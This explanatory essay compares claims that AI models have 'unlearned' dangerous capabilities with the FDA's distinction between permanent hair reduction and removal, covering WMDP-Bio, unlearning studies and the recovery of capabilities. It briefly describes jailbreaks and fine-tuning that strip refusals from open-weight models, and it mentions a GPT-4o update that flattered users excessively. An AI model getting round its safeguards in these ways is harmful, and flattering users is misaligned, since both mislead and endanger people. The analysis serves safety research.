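# "Permanent reduction" or "removal": how to word claims that an AI model has lost a dangerous capability

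## What developers claim when they say a capability is gone

Machine unlearning is the attempt to alter a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model so that it loses specified data, knowledge or capabilities. A capability is what a model can do in some domain, and researchers usually estimate it from a test score. The field began with privacy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) recounts that most early methods aimed to erase particular records or facts. Developers now also target whole domains, such as what a model could contribute to a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The word "unlearning" covers the attempt whether or not it works, so a claim that a developer has applied unlearning to a model doesn't establish that the model has lost the capability.

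What must be true of a model for a developer to say that it has unlearned a dangerous capability? If tests cannot establish this, developers might do better to claim a measured reduction and report how much of the capability returned after which treatment. There is a precedent in medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of hair-removal lasers claim "permanent hair reduction", defined by how many hairs regrow over a set period, but not "permanent removal".

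### How a model comes to have a capability

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta, has about seven billion. The developer sets the weights through pretraining, which runs text through the model (trillions of words and word fragments, for current systems) and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets slightly better at predicting what comes next. The model learns facts about chemistry, without anyone entering them individually, because they help it predict text about chemistry. The weights that hold those facts are also used for other subjects, so there is no separate entry for a developer to find and delete.

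Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and it takes little compute. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, say that pretraining Llama 2 7B took more than 184,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and that their own fine-tuning of it took about one. Changes made with so little compute may not alter the model deeply. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, review evidence that models get most of their core knowledge from pretraining, and that this knowledge is hard to remove or change much afterward.

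Whether a developer can withdraw a model also depends on who holds the weights. A company that keeps them on its own servers can withdraw a model, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it reverted an update to GPT-4o that outside testers had found excessively flattering. The weights of an open-weight model are public, so anyone can run and alter it. OpenAI has also released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues report is downloaded over three million times a month from a single site. If OpenAI stopped distributing it, people would keep using and sharing the existing copies. So if a developer claims that an open-weight model lacks some capability and means the claim to last, it has to hold for every altered version that strangers will make.

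### Ways of taking a capability away

Developers usually rely on refusal training, which fine-tunes the model to decline harmful requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Users keep finding wordings, known as jailbreaks, that draw out the answers anyway, and someone with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines' account of how it released two open-weight models in 2026, describes how the company fine-tuned its own models to comply with harmful requests to see what they could do without refusals. The company does not count refusal as a durable safeguard for published weights.

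Unlearning after training aims to remove the knowledge itself. The developer typically picks a forget set (examples whose effect on the model should be removed) and a retain set (examples whose effect should be kept), then adjusts the weights so that the model does badly on the forget set and performs as before on the retain set. Li and colleagues' method disrupts the model's internal signals when it processes hazardous text and keeps them close to their original values on harmless text. The appeal is that if the knowledge has really gone, a jailbreak that gets past the model's refusal still can't retrieve it. Li and colleagues had in mind companies that keep their weights private and would apply the method before serving the model to customers.

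A capability is suppressed when a model no longer shows it in ordinary use but its weights still hold it in recoverable form. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), distinguishes suppression from removal and points out that a refusal is not enough to establish removal.

In pretraining data filtering, the developer leaves material on a topic out of the data before the model is first trained, so there is no knowledge to remove later. Only whoever does the pretraining can use this method, and only for models not yet built. A filtered model can still gain the capability afterward. Li and colleagues noted that users can put the missing knowledge into the weights by fine-tuning, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the model may pick up the capability from outside tools, such as an online search, without any change to its weights.

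### A stand-in for the danger

To claim that any of this worked, developers need a score. Researchers don't want to publish an exam on how to build a weapon, so they use a proxy benchmark, a test of related but less dangerous knowledge. This literature often uses WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy that Li and colleagues released. According to *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 account by the research group EleutherAI of its work on filtering, WMDP-Bio has about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on prerequisite knowledge. Academics and consultants wrote the questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge.

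Each question has four options, so a model that guesses gets 25% on average. Developers describe a score near 25% as "at chance" to say that nothing is left, but the score doesn't quite show that. Pure guessing on 1,200 questions yields 300 right answers on average, with a standard deviation of 15, so anything from about 22.5% to 27.5% is unremarkable. A model that still knows the answers to 24 of the questions and guesses at the rest has an expected score of 26.5%, which is within that range. A single run at chance is therefore good evidence that little is left, at least in a form that shows up under ordinary questioning.

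The inference from test score to danger is weaker still. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use. They do not argue that a model with a high score is dangerous, since it may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. WMDP-Bio measures knowledge closely related to a dangerous capability, so a fall in the score indicates a loss of that knowledge.

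### Completeness and permanence

"Gone" can mean that nothing is left (completeness) or that what was lost will not return (permanence). Neither implies the other. One model might lose all its knowledge of a subject and relearn it in an afternoon of fine-tuning, while another might lose only nine tenths but never regain it, whatever anyone tried. Laser makers who say "permanent reduction" are claiming permanence without completeness.

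Writers on unlearning often run the two together. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) lists among its criteria for a good method that the information "should be permanently removed from the model", which demands both at once. Xu and colleagues cut more finely. They ask separately whether a removal resists deliberate attempts at recovery and whether it lasts through ordinary later updates, both of which fall under permanence here. (They also use the word "completeness", but for something narrower: whether the tests covered every required part of a system, including its stored memories and search indexes.)

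In a 2023 paper, Eldan and Russinovich, two researchers at Microsoft, tried to make Llama 2 7B respond to the Harry Potter novels as if it had never read them. They compiled a dictionary of about 1,500 names and expressions specific to the books, with a generic substitute for each ("Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts), and used it to estimate what a model that hadn't read the books might predict at each point in the text. They then fine-tuned Llama towards those predictions. With about one GPU-hour of fine-tuning, they wrote, "we effectively erase the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter-related content". The model's score on their own familiarity test, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007, and its results on general benchmarks barely changed.

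Apart from the word "effectively", that is a claim that nothing is left, but not that the loss is permanent. Eldan and Russinovich proposed further training to restore what the treatment had removed unintentionally. They were also more careful in the body of the paper than in the abstract. They reported a few leaks, warned that testing with prompts might miss other ways to get at the knowledge, and published the model so that others could attack it.

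In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) put ten queries to the model on a desktop computer and got two answers that named Harry Potter outright and two that came close. One of the outright answers correctly traced a word coined for the books to the Harry Potter series, but credited the series to Terry Pratchett. Shostack called the erasure claim "overbroad". Ten queries are too few to estimate how much knowledge remained, but they are enough to refute a claim that none did.

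Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the model more thoroughly in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. Its familiarity score was 77% below the original model's and stayed lower when they asked in Spanish or Russian, so the fine-tuning had some effect. But the treated model performed about as well as the original on trivia questions about the books, and slightly better on short-answer questions. They attribute this to how familiarity is scored. A high score requires the model to produce terms specific to Harry Potter, which the fine-tuning had trained it not to do, so the score mostly measured the effect of that training.

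The trivia result involved no further training, so it is direct evidence against the claim that the removal was complete. Lynch and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 8,000 sentences from the books, about a tenth of the whole text, and its familiarity with the books came close to the original model's. This is evidence against permanence, but it is less clear, because the sentences came from the material the model was supposed to have lost and some of the gain may be new learning. Fine-tuning a model that had never seen the books on the same sentences would help separate new learning from recovered knowledge.

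### Claims from 2025 and 2026

Claims about dangerous capabilities have often been worded more strongly. In August 2025 the University of Oxford issued a press statement, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, about the filtering study it had carried out with EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. In the statement, Stephen Casper, a co-author at the institute, said that because the team had removed the unwanted knowledge from the start, the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

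This statement treats the model's ignorance as permanent because it is complete, but that doesn't follow. Every model starts pretraining with no knowledge and learns through training, so initial ignorance of a subject may slow learning but cannot prevent it. The same press statement also includes a bounded claim, that the model resisted training on up to 25,000 papers on the topic, which an experiment can show. The headline also refers to "performing dangerous tasks", but the evidence on biological risk came from multiple-choice questions.

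The study team's account is much more careful than the press statement. EleutherAI reports that the filtered models scored near chance on WMDP-Bio, and that fine-tuning on relevant papers raised the scores of all the models but still left the filtered ones below the ordinary model. It calls this "tamper-resistance" as opposed to "tamper-robustness", and says it does not expect filtering to hold against unlimited good data. Seven months after the press statement, Casper, O'Brien and others wrote, "With enough fine-tuning on enough data, safeguards for any model can be undone". It would be unfair to treat a line in a press statement as the team's considered view, but people outside the field are likely to read that line.

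In March 2026, Hirundo, a company that sells unlearning, made a stronger claim with less evidence. It announced that its engine "permanently removes the underlying representations of unwanted behaviors". The targets were social bias and weakness to prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), not dangerous capabilities, but a buyer might hope for the same claim about those. The results in the announcement are partial reductions. Successful prompt injections fell by 90.8% on one model, which leaves about one in eleven of those that used to succeed, and by 60% on another. Bias fell by 53% and 43% on the two models for which the announcement lists it. These may well be useful improvements, but they contradict the claim if "removes" means complete removal. The announcement also reports no test of whether the behaviors can be recovered, so it gives no evidence for "permanently".

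Other developers have chosen weaker verbs. In the model card for its open-weight release, OpenAI wrote that "we filtered the data for harmful content in pre-training" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). This describes what the company did but not what the model can still do. By contrast, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, reported that filtering cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to a random baseline, which most naturally means that the margin above guessing fell by a third. Thinking Machines asks whether dangerous capabilities "can be reduced" by filtering or by later treatment, and calls this an open research question.

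Anthropic used the same verb in April 2026 about the hacking abilities of its model Claude Opus 4.7, writing that during training "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". Anthropic did not claim in that sentence that the reduction was complete or permanent, so a test that recovered the abilities would not contradict it. But Anthropic also gave no figure for the reduction in the announcement, so a fall of one percentage point would be enough to make the sentence true.

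## What the FDA means by permanent hair reduction

The FDA's definition of permanent hair reduction sets how long the reduction must last, at least up to about a year, but not how large it must be. Anthropic's sentence about Claude Opus 4.7 also doesn't specify the size of the reduction.

In December 1997, the FDA cleared a diode laser simply "to remove hair", according to HairFacts' *510(k) intended use statements*, a list on a consumer website. By the following summer, its wording was more specific. In a July 21, 1998 letter reproduced in Innolitics (1998), a database of device files, the FDA told Palomar Medical Products that it could claim permanent hair reduction for the EpiLaser, a ruby laser, but not permanent elimination or permanent removal of all the hair in the treated area. The FDA defined permanent hair reduction as a "long term, stable reduction" in the number of hairs that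 grow back after a course of treatment.

The FDA's *Laser Facts*, a consumer page last updated in February 2008, makes the same distinction, with "NOT" in capitals between "permanent reduction" and "permanent removal". According to the page, makers may call laser hair removal permanent only if the FDA decides they have enough data to show it.

### The definition clause by clause

The FDA's definition sets no minimum for the reduction. A laser that lowered the number of hairs by 5% and kept it at that level would satisfy the wording. The FDA also doesn't set a confidence level, so a maker can't tell from the definition how sure it has to be that a fall in the count is more than chance.

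The FDA's definition counts hairs, but some lasers leave thinner, paler hairs behind, and an assessor has to decide whether to include them. HairFacts' *Permanent hair removal* gives the FDA's accepted definition as a stable reduction in "coarse dark hairs", while the FDA's own wording is just "hairs". Under the narrower version, a follicle that switched from a dark hair to a faint one would no longer be counted, even though it still grew a hair.

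The follow-up period begins when the course of treatment ends, and the course may include several sessions. That starting point is hard to apply to devices that people keep using. Innolitics (2024) lists a home laser, the Epilaser Pro, that the FDA cleared both for hair removal "sustained with periodic treatments" and for permanent reduction. For a customer who keeps up the periodic treatments, the follow-up period never begins.

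The FDA has defined "long-term" and "stable" in two ways. On the 2008 page, the number of regrowing hairs must stay steady for longer than a full growth cycle of the follicles, which the FDA puts at four to twelve months depending on the part of the body. Recent clearances often use fixed times after treatment instead. In February 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared a laser from Xi'an Taibo Laser Beauty Company, under file number K252048, with a definition based on counts at 6, 9 and 12 months after treatment ends. The FDA's 2019 clearance of the EpiLaze laser uses the same times. The older wording remained in use after 2019, however. Innolitics' *Alexandrite and Nd:YAG Laser models CANLASE and TORLASE* (2022) shows a November 2022 clearance that refers only to regrowth "after a treatment regime".

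Fixed dates are easier to check than the 2008 version's requirement of more than one growth cycle, and they are at least as strict over much of the body. Krasniqi, McClurg and colleagues (2022), in *Efficacy of lasers and light sources in long-term hair reduction*, give the growth cycle of facial hair as about six months, so a count at twelve months covers two cycles. The cycle for hair on the calf and thigh is about a year. The 2008 version is stricter for those areas, because a count at twelve months comes just as the first cycle ends.

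Neither version specifies how much the counts may change before they are no longer stable, and neither covers the third year. If half the hair grew back in the thirtieth month, the maker's claim would still be true under the 2026 clearance's definition. The indications for use in the 1998 clearance refer to "stable long-term, or permanent, hair reduction", as though "permanent" were another word for long-term and stable.

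The public files show no sign that FDA reviewers applied a minimum percentage reduction to lasers, though they could have used one that they left out of the definition. Palomar's study recorded hair and skin responses before treatment and at 1, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 24 months, a longer follow-up than the definition now requires. But the summary in Innolitics reports the result only as "a permanent reduction of hair", without a percentage or the number of patients.

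The nearest thing to a threshold comes from an older clearance for another kind of device. In 1990 the FDA cleared the Epilator 629, an electrified tweezer from American Hair Removal System, for "permanent hair removal". According to the reviewer's evaluation, quoted in *Petition for Reconsideration* (James, 2001), the FDA had no guideline for testing permanent removal and had not defined permanence, so the reviewer used a test from a trade body, the International Guild of Professional Electrologists. On each shin of five people, the company's investigator removed 50 hairs with the tweezer and 50 with a conventional electrolysis needle, then checked both patches weekly for nine weeks. About 30 of the 50 hairs grew back in each patch. The reviewer accepted that both devices had permanently removed at least 40% of the hairs and so met the guild's definition.

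That is a poor threshold. Nine weeks is about a sixth of the growth cycle of leg hair, and the hair count included no tweezed-only patch for comparison, so some of the missing hairs might have been missing anyway. James also alleged that the company had copied its data from a rival's promotional material, and asked the FDA to withdraw the clearance.

### Why the clock runs for months

A hair follicle grows a hair for a period that varies with body site, age, sex, season and hormones, then spends about three weeks shutting down and about three months at rest before it starts again. Krasniqi and colleagues put the whole cycle at seven months in the armpit and eight on the forearm.

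The laser heats melanin, the pigment in dark hair, and the heat damages nearby cells. *Laser Treatment in Hirsutism* (Bhat, Bashir and colleagues, 2020) therefore describes the ideal patient as someone with fair skin and dark hair. A resting follicle has no pigment at its base, so a pulse may do it little harm. Follicles are probably most vulnerable early in the growth phase, when the new hair's pigmented bulb is close to the bulge, the part of the follicle whose cells the laser needs to injure. Only some follicles are at that stage during any one session, which is one reason treatment takes several sessions.

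An empty follicle may be destroyed or only dormant, and someone counting hairs on the surface can't tell which without waiting long enough. Suppose a patch of skin has 100 follicles, 70 of which show a hair on any given day. Treatment destroys 30 follicles and sends the other 70 into rest together. A month later the patch is bare, and the reduction appears to be 100%. A few months after that, all the survivors are growing hair at once, so the count is back to 70 and the reduction appears to be zero. Eventually the survivors fall out of sync again, and the count settles at 70% of 70, or 49 hairs. That is 30% below the starting count, the same as the share of follicles destroyed.

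Real hair counts can vary about as much. In *Simulated consumer use of a battery-powered, hand-held, portable diode laser (810 nm)* (2007), 77 people treated themselves three times with a home laser. One month after the last treatment, they had 60% less hair on average than before they started. The reduction was 24% at two months and 6% at three. It then rose to 41% at six months, and was 31% at nine and 33% at twelve. Follicles growing in step would produce this pattern, although changes of season or inconsistent counting might also have contributed.

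Someone who stopped after a month would have reported that the laser removed most of the hair, and someone who counted once at three months would have reported that it did almost nothing. The counts at 6, 9 and 12 months support a claim of about a third. This is the best argument for the FDA's schedule: the dates come from how long a surviving follicle can take to show itself. (A language model has no growth cycle, so a developer would need some other basis for deciding how long and how hard to look for recovery.)

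Hair can also appear in a treated area without any treated follicle recovering. Some follicles produce only fine, pale hair, with little pigment for the laser to heat. If the patient's hormones later change, those follicles may start to grow thick, dark hair. Excess androgens, most often from polycystic ovary syndrome, cause this in many women. A hair count can't distinguish this new growth from regrowth, and the definition contains no rule for doing so. Similarly, when Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned the Harry Potter model, it was unclear whether the model had recovered its old knowledge or learned it anew.

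Hormones may also matter in children, who have not yet gone through puberty. *Laser and light therapy for pediatric hair removal* (2023), a review based mostly on case reports, concluded that hair may return more often in children than in adults.

Treatment occasionally seems to make hair grow. Dermatologists watch for this effect, which they call paradoxical hair growth. *Medical laser hair removal* (2025), a study of patients who received several types of laser in rotation, reported no cases. An average reduction can hide such cases, because other patients' hair loss offsets the extra growth. The FDA's definition doesn't specify how many people in a study must benefit, so a maker could meet it with a device that worked well for most customers but increased hair growth in a few.

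### What the hair counts show

Krasniqi and colleagues searched for randomised trials that had followed patients for at least one full growth cycle of the hair being treated. They screened 893 papers and found five such trials, with 223 patients in total. One armpit trial they discuss had called its results long-term after six months, although the growth cycle of armpit hair is seven months. The table gives the average reduction in hair count compared with before treatment. Nd:YAG, alexandrite and diode are types of laser. Intense pulsed light (IPL) comes from a filtered flash lamp.

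| Site and sample | Last follow-up | Fall at first follow-up | Fall at last follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs, 20 people | 18 months | Nd:YAG 74%, alexandrite 80% and 86% (two beam widths), both lasers combined 80% | Nd:YAG 74%, alexandrite 76% and 84%, combined 78% |
| Armpits, 30 women | 12 months | Diode 60%, IPL 42% | Diode 69%, IPL 53% |
| Face, 100 women | 12 months | Alexandrite 65%, diode 70%, Nd:YAG 60% | Alexandrite 35%, diode 33%, Nd:YAG 30% |
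| Face, 35 women with excess hair | 6 months | Diode 68%, IPL 77% | Diode 34%, IPL 40% |
| Face, 38 women with polycystic ovary syndrome | 6 months | Alexandrite 52%, IPL 21% | Alexandrite 46%, IPL 27% |

No group lost all its hair, so "reduction" is the right word for every row of the table. It is harder to tell whether the reduction was stable. Between the first and last follow-up, the reduction barely changed on the legs, increased in the armpits, and shrank by about half in two of the face trials. The table has only two counts for each treatment, so it doesn't show whether the women's hair in those two trials was still growing back at the last visit. The home-laser study was not a randomised comparison of devices, but it is more useful for judging stability because it has three counts from the six-month mark onward.

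Krasniqi and colleagues conclude that sites with longer growth cycles kept more of their hair reduction. The legs did best and the face worst, but the leg figures come from 20 people, and the review treats the armpit trial as a leg trial when explaining the diode results. Two of the three face trials also recruited women with excess facial hair or a hormonal disorder, so hormones might account for some of the difference.

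The reviewers considered none of the five trials to be of high quality and judged the risk of bias unclear in four. The largest trial did not report statistical tests or how many women dropped out. Every participant had brown or black hair. The reviewers also complain that few trials in the field compare treated skin with untreated skin, which would reveal changes not caused by the laser.

Earlier reviewers had even less evidence. *Laser and photoepilation for unwanted hair growth* (Haedersdal and Gøtzsche, 2006) found a reduction of about 50% up to six months after treatment with alexandrite and diode lasers, but no documented long-term removal with any device. *Evidence-based review of hair removal using lasers and light sources* (Haedersdal and Wulf, 2006) found no evidence of hair removal that was both complete and persistent. By then, makers had been claiming permanent reduction with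 the FDA's permission for eight years. These findings don't contradict the FDA, which had never accepted that lasers removed all the hair, but independent evidence that the reduction was permanent was scarce.

Evidence is still fairly scarce. *Efficacy of Laser in Hair Removal* (2023) pooled 13 randomised trials with 652 people and found fewer hairs after diode laser treatment than in control groups, both within three months and at around six months. The pooled differences are 13 and 11 standard deviations, which are hard to believe for a treatment that roughly halves the number of hairs, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size. The review recommends longer follow-up.

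Some researchers use the FDA's phrase without measuring on anything like the FDA's schedule. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of laser hair reduction using a home use laser*, Hendricks, Nxumalo and colleagues (2023) set out to evaluate "permanent hair reduction" in the armpits of 15 women and made their last count three weeks after treatment. Three weeks is about a tenth of a growth cycle, and at that point a destroyed follicle looks the same as a dormant one.

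The longest follow-up was 18 months in Krasniqi and colleagues' five trials and 24 months in Palomar's study, so these studies can't support a claim about hair in the third year.

### Electrolysis and the claim of removal

Practitioners have traditionally described needle electrolysis as permanent removal. The electrologist slides a fine needle into a follicle and passes a current through the needle's tip. The current federal regulation, *Needle-type epilator* in the eCFR, describes the device as intended to destroy the dermal papilla, the cluster of cells at the base of the follicle from which the hair grows.

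The claim that electrolysis is permanent rests on how it works. If the current destroys the cells that make a hair, that hair won't return, and there is no need to wait a year to find out. How often the needle succeeds is uncertain. In the five-person test from the 1990 file, more than half of the hairs had grown back within nine weeks of a single needle treatment. Electrologists deal with this by treating each hair separately and re-treating the ones that survive, so in principle enough visits could clear the area.

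A laser maker's claim of permanent hair reduction is true if the hair count stays down, whatever happened inside the follicles. An electrolysis claim is about what happened inside the follicles. Hirundo made a similar claim when it announced that its engine removes the "underlying representations" of a behaviour, because that describes what happened inside the model. A lower score on a behavioural test can't by itself establish that those representations were removed.

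The FDA has found the mechanism claim troublesome. Its October 1998 rule, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices*, moved tweezer-type epilators, which grip a hair and run current down it, into the FDA's least regulated class. Eight of the ten public comments, including some from professional associations and practitioners, objected that the tweezers do not remove hair permanently. Some pointed out that hair does not conduct electricity, so the current could hardly reach the papilla. The FDA agreed that it had no significant body of evidence for permanent removal. It deleted the phrase "destroying the papilla of a hair" from its description of the tweezers because many people take those words to mean permanent removal. It also conceded that permanent removal had no universally accepted medical definition.

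Yet the rule didn't cancel older clearances. HairFacts' *FDA on GHR* reproduces the FDA's reply to an enquiry about the Guaranty Hair Removal System, a tweezer that the agency had cleared in 1991 for "permanent hair removal", and that clearance still stood. So at the end of the 1990s a company could sell an electrified tweezer as permanent removal, while Palomar, with up to 24 months of observations, could claim only permanent reduction for its laser. The claims differed because of when each company had applied and what it had compared its device with. The laser files are the better source for the FDA's distinction, because the agency did not apply it consistently across devices.

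Electrologists also objected to the laser wording. *AEA Challenges Palomar EpiLaser Labeling For "Permanent Hair Reduction"*, a trade-press report in The Gray Sheet, records that the American Electrology Association questioned the July 1998 clearance. Its members had a commercial interest, since lasers were taking their customers. The association has since used the distinction to promote electrolysis, telling customers on its page *How does electrolysis compare to other hair removal methods?* that laser "provides hair reduction, not permanent hair removal", and that electrolysis is the only method the FDA recognises as permanent.

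### How a new laser gets the claim

Most makers of hair-removal lasers do not have to demonstrate permanent reduction themselves. They use a route called premarket notification, or 510(k), and argue that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. If the FDA agrees, it clears the new device for sale.

Palomar used this route in 1998. It cited an earlier clearance of its own EpiLaser as the predicate and reported no technological differences between the two. The claim was new, so Palomar supplied a clinical study to support it. Others could then cite the 1998 clearance as a predicate. Innolitics' *LIGHTSHEER LONG PULSE RUBY LASER*, the file for a laser the FDA cleared in March 1999, lists the 1998 EpiLaser among its predicates and repeats the claim of "stable long-term, or permanent" reduction.

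Xi'an Taibo's new machine, cleared in February 2026, carries the same claim as its predicate, a laser from Shandong Moonlight Electronics (K250431). Their indications for use are word for word the same apart from the name. The company's summary, which the FDA published with its letter, covers tests of electrical safety, laser safety and the effect of the materials on skin, but contains no hair counts for either laser. Its section on clinical tests consists of one sentence: "No clinical study is included in this submission." The definition on the label refers to hairs counted at 6, 9 and 12 months, but the company did not have to count hairs on people treated with this machine. Innolitics' *IPL Hair Removal Device (KCA511/KCA516/KCA522)* describes another device whose permanent-reduction claim is supported only by bench tests.

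This system is defensible because a laser's effect on a follicle depends on physical quantities such as its wavelength and the energy it delivers, so two lasers that match on these should give similar results. A year-long trial for every near-copy would be expensive and might teach doctors little.

The strength of the argument depends on how closely the two devices match. Both lasers in the 2026 file emit light at 808 nanometres, but the new laser delivers at most 32.4 joules per square centimetre, while the predicate delivers up to 65. The new laser's longest pulse is 75 milliseconds, and the predicate's is 320. The company calls the difference in energy slight and notes that its own range falls inside the predicate's. That is a decent argument for safety, since the new laser can't burn anyone with more energy than the predicate could deliver. It is a weaker argument for effectiveness, because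 if the predicate's lasting results depended on settings in the upper half of its range, the new laser could not reproduce them.

In a related case, the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulator, refused to let a company rely on an earlier device's evidence in this way. According to The Rose Sheet's *NAD*, a trade-press report, the FDA had cleared the Capillus82, a laser cap for regrowing hair, as equivalent to an earlier model from the same maker. The Division held that clinical findings from the earlier cap could not substantiate advertising claims for the untested one. A company can therefore have permission to sell a device with a claim on its label and still lack the evidence to advertise that claim. An AI developer would face the same objection if it tested one model for recovery of a capability and then repeated the claim for its successor.

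### What buyers take "permanent" to mean

The FDA's distinction protects consumers only if they notice it, and the usual names don't help them do so. K252048 is a "Hair Removal Machine" whose indications read "hair removal, permanent hair reduction", which puts "removal" right next to "permanent". "Removal" on its own doesn't imply that the effect lasts, since a razor also removes hair. The FDA (2023) cleared a home device for "removal of unwanted body and/or facial hair" with no claim of permanence. The only claim the FDA withholds is permanent removal, but a hurried reader could easily combine the two words and infer it.

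HairFacts, which campaigns against misleading claims about hair removal, holds that most consumers take "permanent" to mean lasting forever. *Laser Hair Removal* (Pastor Navarro, 2026), an article on a University of Texas site, calls the belief that laser treatment is permanent one of the biggest misconceptions about it. Both claims are plausible, but they are the writers' impressions rather than survey results, so they don't show how many customers misread "permanent reduction" or whether a printed definition would correct the misreading.

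HairFacts proposes calling hair removal permanent if the person can go a year after the last treatment without using any other method, a test that doesn't require counting hairs. The site admits that a year might be too short to establish true permanence, but expects that most people would be happy with one treatment a year. By that standard, many of the 100 women in the largest face trial would probably not have called their results permanent, since on average they still had about two thirds of their hair after twelve months.

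## Removal: matching a model that never saw the data

In its 1998 rule on electrified tweezers, the FDA conceded that permanent removal had no universally accepted medical definition. Researchers who work on unlearning do have a strict definition of removal. They compare the treated model with a reference model trained in the same way but without the material in question. If nobody can tell the two apart, the developer has removed the material's influence.

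Under this definition, the treated model should score about as well as a reference model that never saw the data. If the data is a chemistry textbook, the reference model will still get some of the textbook's questions right, because it was trained on other chemistry texts or because it guesses well, so the treated model's score shouldn't be zero either. A treated model that refused every chemistry question would be easy to tell apart from the reference model, so it would not meet the definition.

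### The definition in symbols

Training involves chance. A developer starts from random weights and usually feeds in the data in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. The definition therefore compares probabilities over many possible runs. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out the standard version. Let D be the training data, S the forget set, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. The reference model is M = A(D∖S), the result of training on D with S left out. The treated model is T = U(A(D), S, D), the result of training on everything and then applying the unlearning procedure. For every collection R of possible models, two inequalities must hold:

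Pr[T ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M ∈ R] + δ

Pr[M ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[T ∈ R] + δ

For any property a model might have, the chance that the treated model has it must be at most e^ε times the chance that the reference model has it, plus a small allowance δ. The same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical, which *The Unseen Threat* (2026) and others call exact unlearning.

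Suppose the property is answering one particular question correctly, 10% of reference models would do so, and ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. Let p be the treated model's chance of answering correctly. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, the first inequality requires p to be at most 1.105 × 10% + 1%, or about 12.1%. The second requires 10% ≤ 1.105p + 1%, so p must be at least 8.1%. An unlearning procedure whose models never answered correctly would break the second inequality. If ε is 3 and δ is unchanged, the same inequalities, applied to wrong answers as well, allow any p between about 0.4% and 96%. A developer who claims (ε, δ)-unlearning without giving the values of ε and δ has therefore claimed very little.

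The property can also be one that appears only after further processing, such as scoring above 60% on a test after a given course of fine-tuning. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, point out that the guarantee carries over to anything computed from the treated model. So if ε and δ are small, fine-tuning should restore the capability to the treated model about as fast as it would teach it to the reference model, which is why some recovery tests use a retrained model as a control. The reference model can learn the capability, so the treated model can too, and even a perfect removal, though complete in this sense, isn't permanent.

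### Examples and concepts

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the field has used "unlearning" for two problems. They call the first "untraining", which means undoing the effect of the particular examples in the forget set. They reserve "unlearning" for the second, which means undoing a whole concept or behaviour that those examples only sample. Because most researchers use "unlearning" for both, "concept unlearning" is a clearer name for the second, although Triantafillou and colleagues find that label too loose.

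They illustrate the difference with a model trained to classify shapes, using data that includes many circles and a few stars. The forget set contains two of the circles and one star. After perfect untraining, the model still classifies the two circles correctly, because it learned about circles from the others. It gets the star wrong, because few other stars remain in the data. After perfect concept unlearning, it gets all circles and stars wrong, including those outside the forget set, and still classifies the other shapes correctly.

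For untraining, the developer trains the reference model without S. For concept unlearning, the developer must train it without any example of the concept, a larger set that Triantafillou and colleagues write as S^full. The unlearning procedure still receives only the sample S and has to generalise from it.

A model may therefore still answer correctly after perfect untraining. How often it does depends on how much the examples affected the model. Triantafillou and colleagues measure this with a memorisation score, which is the probability that a model gets an example right after training on all the data, minus the probability that it gets it right after training on everything except that example. A photo of a cat mislabelled "chair" has a high score, because no model would give that label without having seen it, while an ordinary photo of a cat has a score near zero. If a forget set made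 almost no difference to the model, the developer can untrain that set perfectly by leaving the model unchanged.

In some published work on dangerous knowledge, the right answer may be to leave the model unchanged. Triantafillou and colleagues note that researchers often start from a pretrained model without knowing what its training data contained, so their forget set may not have been in it. If it wasn't, training without the forget set would produce the original model.

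In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested generalisation by building reference models. They first pretrained language models on 33.6 billion tokens (words and word fragments) and looked for 50-token passages whose second half a model would produce exactly when given the first half. The model with 1.6 billion weights completed about 150,000 such passages. They then deleted every exact copy of the passages from the data and trained new models from scratch, which still completed up to 40% of the passages word for word.

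For each surviving passage they looked up, Liu and colleagues found near-duplicates that the deletion had missed. They then deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage. The share of passages that survived fell to about 1%, mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals, but the filter also discarded about 31% of the training data. The 40% figure is therefore mainly evidence that a forget set of exact copies is too narrow, and the 31% gives some idea of how much training data is lost with a wide one.

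For broad capabilities, it may be impossible to say what S^full contains. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection, which means finding the outlines of things in an image. A model might learn this from almost any photograph, so there is no natural set of examples to leave out, and they exclude such capabilities from their definition. Hacking may be similar. A developer who wanted to remove it would have to identify the programming examples that taught the model to find flaws in software, which might be most of them.

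### When a developer can prove removal

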